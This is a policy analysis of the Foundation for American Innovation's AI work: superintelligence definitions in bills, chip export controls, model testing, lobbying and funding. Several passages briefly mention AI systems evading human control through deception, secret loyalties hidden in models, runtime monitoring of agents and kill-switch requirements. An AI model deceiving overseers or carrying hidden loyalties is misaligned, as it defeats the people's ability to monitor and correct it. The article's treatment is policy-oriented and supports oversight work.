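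Hammond's choice of word could have consequences he didn't intend. He maintains that frontier models are already superintelligent by any commonsense definition. If legislators accept that, a ban on superintelligence becomes a ban on existing products. People who want frontier AI stopped could quote him as an expert from the technology-friendly right who agrees that the dangerous technology is already here, while opponents of a ban could quote him to show that superintelligence has arrived and is mostly doing mathematics. A court would apply the bill's definition whatever FAI calls the models, but his use of the same word would matter a lot in a debate over whether to pass the bill, because few participants will have read the definition.

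How widely a law should define superintelligence depends on what it does to the systems it covers. Covering one model too many wastes some money if the law only requires a company to test it, but if the law bans the model, the mistake removes a useful product and might send someone to prison. FAI's low threshold is therefore reasonable for a law that only requires testing or planning, but would be a poor one for a ban. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938 (text on Congress.wiki), would have a federal program develop options for oversight, including possible nationalization, if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". If officials used the word as Hammond does, they would have to start this planning at once, and starting early would take some staff time.

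### Bills that don't need the word

The three main proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable models avoid this problem by covering "frontier" or "advanced" AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

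Under each proposal, a model comes to the regulator's attention because it is at the frontier, and whether the government can block it depends on the danger it poses. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether it had surpassed human beings. Trahan had already worked with the same category in June. The first title of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan draft bill (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), covers "frontier artificial intelligence governance".

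"Frontier" needs a definition too, since the frontier moves. One common solution is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked, applied its reporting rules as a stopgap to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of text. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A spam filter with a million parameters and a billion tokens would need about 6 × 10^15, which is 20 billion times less, so no plausible dispute about wording would bring it under the rule.

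Computing is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed computing threshold. The 2023 order therefore also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities. According to the order's text in the notes to the U.S. Code, such a model had to be large, trained on broad data, useful in many settings, and very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. These closely resemble three of the ban bill's precursor traits. The 2023 order required developers of models with those abilities to file reports, whereas the ban bill would make it illegal to own one.

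Representative Ted Lieu's approach shows that a law on frontier models depends little on what they are called. Much like FAI, he would reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near a high bar. "Near" is precise enough for naming a model but far too vague for a criminal statute, and his own bill doesn't rely on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of "the most powerful AI systems" to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut those systems down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the newly elected members take their seats.

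In November, Casar also called for a "skinny bill", narrower than his own ban, against recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republican votes. This is close to the target Narayanan prefers, and it would not cover an agent that only does mathematics or finds software flaws. But Casar pointed to the existing bill to explain how such a ban would work, and Reason notes that "recursive self-improvement" appears there only once, without a definition. If the term meant AI building its successors without people, the ban would cover nothing that any company is known to do today, but if it included AI that helps human researchers, the ban would cover a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work.

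## What FAI's experts ask of government, and who pays for the work

Hammond's team has mostly asked Congress for ordinary measures, such as money for an existing agency, tighter export controls on chips and training for the people who build data centers, though Hammond also calls for "entirely new laws". The export controls are closest to becoming law. FAI claims some credit for many other government decisions, but its own account is usually the only evidence. It also takes money from several companies that its proposals would help or constrain, though it doesn't always side with them.

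### The machines that make chips

The team's most detailed request concerns the equipment that makes advanced chips. US law limits what American companies can sell to Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still supply some machines and maintenance that Americans can't. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 to close this gap. Daniel King and Hammond argued for it later that month in FAI's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026). By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. They want to protect that lead by controlling equipment that China can't yet make at scale.

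Many current rules name particular Chinese companies, which can get around them by buying through front companies. The bill would instead ban sales of the most important machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict repairs and software updates at factories run by five leading Chinese chipmakers. The State and Commerce departments would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, and possibly 90 more if talks were going well. If the allies still hadn't agreed, Commerce would have to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US law to foreign machines that contain American parts, software or technology. Most Dutch and Japanese machines do, so the United States could forbid sales that its allies allow.

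The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects this to backfire. It argues that earlier controls gave Chinese toolmakers a captive market, and that Beijing now requires chipmakers who want state approval to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity domestically. King and Hammond call China's effort serious but far behind. They cite a report that Huawei will make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year, which they estimate is less than 1% of the output of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality.

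Both could be right, because controls can slow China now and strengthen its suppliers later. How much the delay is worth depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research within a few years, as Hammond thinks it may, will value even a short delay, while those who think AI will take decades to change the economy have more reason to worry about creating a competitor.

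The allies also object that Washington wants their companies to give up Chinese revenue while, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out, American firms can still sell China some advanced AI chips. Hammond would restrict both the allies' sales and the American ones. In August he and officials from two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action, signed a letter to House leaders, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). They asked for three bills to be included in the annual defense bill: the MATCH Act; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales; and the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry technology that verifies their location, to curb smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved them by votes of 36–8, 42–2 and 42–0.

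FAI was far from the only group pushing for the MATCH Act. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) blames special interests for Congress's tough line and cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, was a driving force behind the bill. Two of the five Chinese companies named in the bill, CXMT and YMTC, also make memory chips. Micron's interest makes it harder to judge how much credit FAI deserves, though it doesn't make the bill a bad one.

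On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval leaders needed to attach three bills to the defense bill. The main one, AI OVERWATCH, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so if the other two bills are the ones in Hammond's letter, as seems likely, the team is about to get most of what it wanted on chips.

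### Testing, model theft, trades and surveillance

King has also asked for more money for CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan propose $100 million in their draft Great American AI Act, which FAI says is in line with his recommendations. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the draft to early June, the same week that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The draft alone gives CAISI no money, because legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, and even a law that authorizes a sum normally leaves the funding to a separate spending bill.

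CAISI has meanwhile gained more access to models through testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Foundation for American Innovation says these agreements extended CAISI's voluntary testing to all five leading US developers. King, Dillingham and Mehta have sent the center two proposals about agents. One is a standard framework for deciding who gets access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The other is a technical design for monitoring agents while they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. These proposals are much closer to the new concepts Hammond calls for than the budget request is.

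The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. The new model can gain much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. King gave technical help with the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance it, though it would still need to pass both chambers. The bill would most benefit companies whose models others want to copy, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both support FAI.

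King's request for training has made more progress, though on a smaller scale. Data centers and the power plants and lines that supply them need electricians and other skilled workers. In a report accompanying its 2027 spending bill for the Labor Department, the House Appropriations Committee encouraged the department to prioritize apprenticeships and industry-approved training for "AI infrastructure trades" and asked for a progress report the following year. Such language usually doesn't bind an agency, but officials who depend on the committee for their budget have good reason to take it seriously.

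FAI has made the least progress on surveillance, and listed none among its successes for the first half of 2026. Dillingham has argued for a negotiated end to the long stalemate over government surveillance powers. AI makes these powers more consequential because it can read millions of messages that no agency has the staff to read. He supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act as a way to keep AI from concentrating power. The 2023 version of that bill would have required warrants for more searches of Americans' communications.

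### A lead over China, and the risks of having one

King and Hammond treat America's lead in computing as something to protect. Their colleague Vinny Pimpale studies what might go wrong if the lead in AI became very large. He wrote "An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence" for AI Frontiers. In July, Drayson reported that a longer paper was on the way and that Pimpale was looking for co-authors.

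Nuclear deterrence works when each side believes enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. AI could weaken that belief by helping one country find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or intercept the few missiles left after a first strike. The weaker country might then prepare its weapons to launch faster or attack while it still could, even if it had overestimated its rival's AI.

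A chip policy could therefore succeed and still make a crisis more dangerous. Neither the April article nor the August letter mentions this risk. A person can want both a lead and a plan for managing it without contradiction, but FAI's export work would be more convincing if it addressed Pimpale's concern.

On 21 October, FAI published an article calling the US–China hotline "a Great Step Forward". The two governments had announced the plan in late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council used "AI" in both places. The White House uses "SI" to mean all AI, so the two texts cover the same incidents. If a later administration took Hammond's advice and reserved the term for frontier agents,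 its diplomats would have to check that both sides still agreed on what to report.

The hotline FAI welcomed was still at the planning stage. On 12 November the US and Chinese governments were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to share good methods for testing advanced models. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for a 23 November discussion, also treats the hotline as unfinished.

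Dillingham argued against a pause in frontier development at a public debate in Chicago, and Hammond joined a Washington panel on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The export-control article suggests one reason to oppose a pause, which is that China could catch up while American companies paused. But that reason is weaker if the controls work, because a country with five times its rival's computing power can pause longer before its rival catches up. It also doesn't apply to a pause that both countries agreed to and could verify.

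### State laws and mandatory rules

FAI as an institution has no position on whether federal law should override state AI laws, and its experts don't simply support or oppose the idea. Dean Ball argued that the Justice Department should challenge the state laws that most clearly violate the Constitution. His main example was Colorado's SB 24-205, which is meant to stop AI from discriminating against people in decisions such as hiring. The department has since joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against that law. FAI says this was the first time the department had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

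Hammond has called the White House's AI framework "real progress", but he and Dillingham called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act a disaster. They have also written about what others can learn from Utah's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. This suggests they see some value in letting states experiment.

FAI's experts differ more clearly over how much the government should compel AI companies to do. Ball wants developers to let the government test models for dangerous abilities before release, under voluntary agreements. He opposes an "FDA for AI" that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The congressional team that Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman propose would have legal authority to test models. The two proposals are compatible, since that team couldn't block a release, but only Ball's lets companies refuse testing.

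Ball supports compulsion in some cases. With Zach Graves and Josh Wentzel, he led an open letter calling on Congress to require companies that synthesize DNA and other genetic material to screen orders and keep records. They worry that AI will spread the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The heads of major AI companies signed the letter, which was easy for them because the requirements would fall on a different industry.

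The day after Hammond's announcement, FAI's legal program published an article about the threat from people who strip the safeguards out of open models.

### How a think tank gets its way

Most congressional offices have few staff who know much about AI, so they benefit from outside experts who can explain a bill's effects or suggest better wording. This is what "technical assistance" usually means. In the first quarter of 2026, FAI published a guide for advocates to one part of this work, *The Appropriations Playbook*, which explains who makes the important federal spending decisions and when. King's success with the trades report is a good example of the method.

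The fellowships work more slowly, by giving staff members contacts at FAI whom they can call if they later have to deal with an AI bill. About 20 people from government, industry, universities and other think tanks take part in each round of the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which was on its third round by the summer. FAI also helps run the AI Policy Leadership Network with the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The network's first group had almost 40 members, some of them from Congress and the executive branch. They traveled to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development and attended private dinners in Washington.

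FAI launched Frontier Legal Defense in June under its general counsel, Tim Hwang. The foundation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) describes a rapid-response team that will fight government overreach, concentrated power and established companies that use the law to protect their position. Its tools include lawsuits and amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone who isn't a party to the case. On 30 October FAI published an amicus brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

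FAI works on lobbying with its sister organization, FAI Action. Representative Josh Harder spoke at FAI Action's launch party, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026). In the same quarter, he had introduced the FREEDOM Act, a bill to make energy permits more predictable. FAI says its work contributed to the bill.

Nearly all the claims about influence rest on FAI's word. Other sources confirm that the Great American AI Act draft exists, for example, but its existence doesn't show that King's advice produced the $100 million or that Ball's proposal shaped the text. FAI words most of these claims carefully. It says that the Colorado suit "follows" Ball's argument, that a White House order on voluntary testing "reflects" his case, and that the draft is "structured like" his proposal. These phrases mean only that events matched the advice, and the government might have done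 the same without it.

Ball's career makes cause and effect especially hard to separate. Five of the successes FAI listed for the second quarter cite his arguments. Officials may have agreed with him because they had worked with him on the AI Action Plan, or they may have hired him because they already agreed.

### Who pays

The Foundation for American Innovation lists its major supporters on its About page but doesn't say how much each gave. FAI also posts its annual tax returns, but US law lets charities keep donors' names out of the public copies. FAI says its revenue grew significantly in 2025. None of this shows what share of FAI's funding comes from AI companies, the figure that would matter most.

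The corporate supporters and event sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, along with the venture capital firm a16z. Some may only have sponsored an event. The foundations are a strikingly mixed group. Several, such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, are longtime funders of conservative causes. Others worry about AI disasters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the vast majority of the AI work it funds is aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. (That update also announced a new name for its AI program, a year before FAI did the same.)

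Disagreement among donors makes it less likely that any one of them controls what FAI's experts write, but it protects less well against interests that the AI companies share. Those companies would all benefit from protection against copying, more data center workers and the absence of a licensing regime. Even the chip controls may help them. Hammond and his co-signers argue that sales to China worsen a shortage that limits American AI capacity, so a ban would leave more chips for American buyers. The main loser would be Nvidia, which FAI doesn't name among its supporters.

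The proposal for a congressional team to look for secret loyalties in commercial models is the best evidence that FAI is independent of its AI sponsors, because a think tank that mainly wanted to please them would have had little reason to publish it.

FAI's dealings with Anthropic are harder to assess. FAI was one of three outside groups that helped the company review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, as part of its election safeguards. FAI doesn't say whether Anthropic paid for this work. In early 2026 Hwang and a colleague had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Department of War, arguing that the government must follow the process Congress set before excluding any company from federal contracts on national security grounds. The principle is reasonable, but FAI would look more independent if it had defended a company that wasn't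 a supporter on the same grounds.

Ball's move to OpenAI raises a similar question, because he now works for a company with its own proposals before Congress while keeping a title at a think tank that advises on the same subject. His new job is public, so readers can take it into account, but FAI doesn't say whether his non-resident position is paid. At a minimum, anything he publishes through FAI about frontier AI should mention that he works at OpenAI.

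FAI's published gift policy bars money from foreign governments and from anyone with substantial ties to China, Russia or four other countries, but it sets no similar limit for American companies whose business FAI's staff write about. For those companies, FAI relies mainly on disclosure and its open voice policy, which presumably also lets staff contradict a donor.

### Whether the name courts the president

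FAI has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the administration. It wrote in its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* that it aspires to be the center-right's "primary vehicle" for shaping technology and industrial policy. Its gala that November featured the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr. Using the president's term has little downside for FAI and might please him.

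But the team has opposed the administration on matters much more important than vocabulary. The Commerce Department still lets Nvidia sell its older H200 chips to China case by case, and in an August letter Hammond and his co-signers complained about legal sales of advanced chips, quoting Trump's AI Action Plan in support. FAI's lawyers also took Anthropic's side against the Department of War. The announcement's advice to stop using SI for every algorithm is a much milder disagreement. Hammond probably believes his argument for a separate name and found it convenient that the president had already made one famous.

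An earlier FAI project makes the browser extension look less like flattery. When the administration told agencies to stop using unclear job titles, FAI's governance team built a website called *Plain Job Titles, Please*, which counts the days since a federal agency last advertised for an "IT Specialist".
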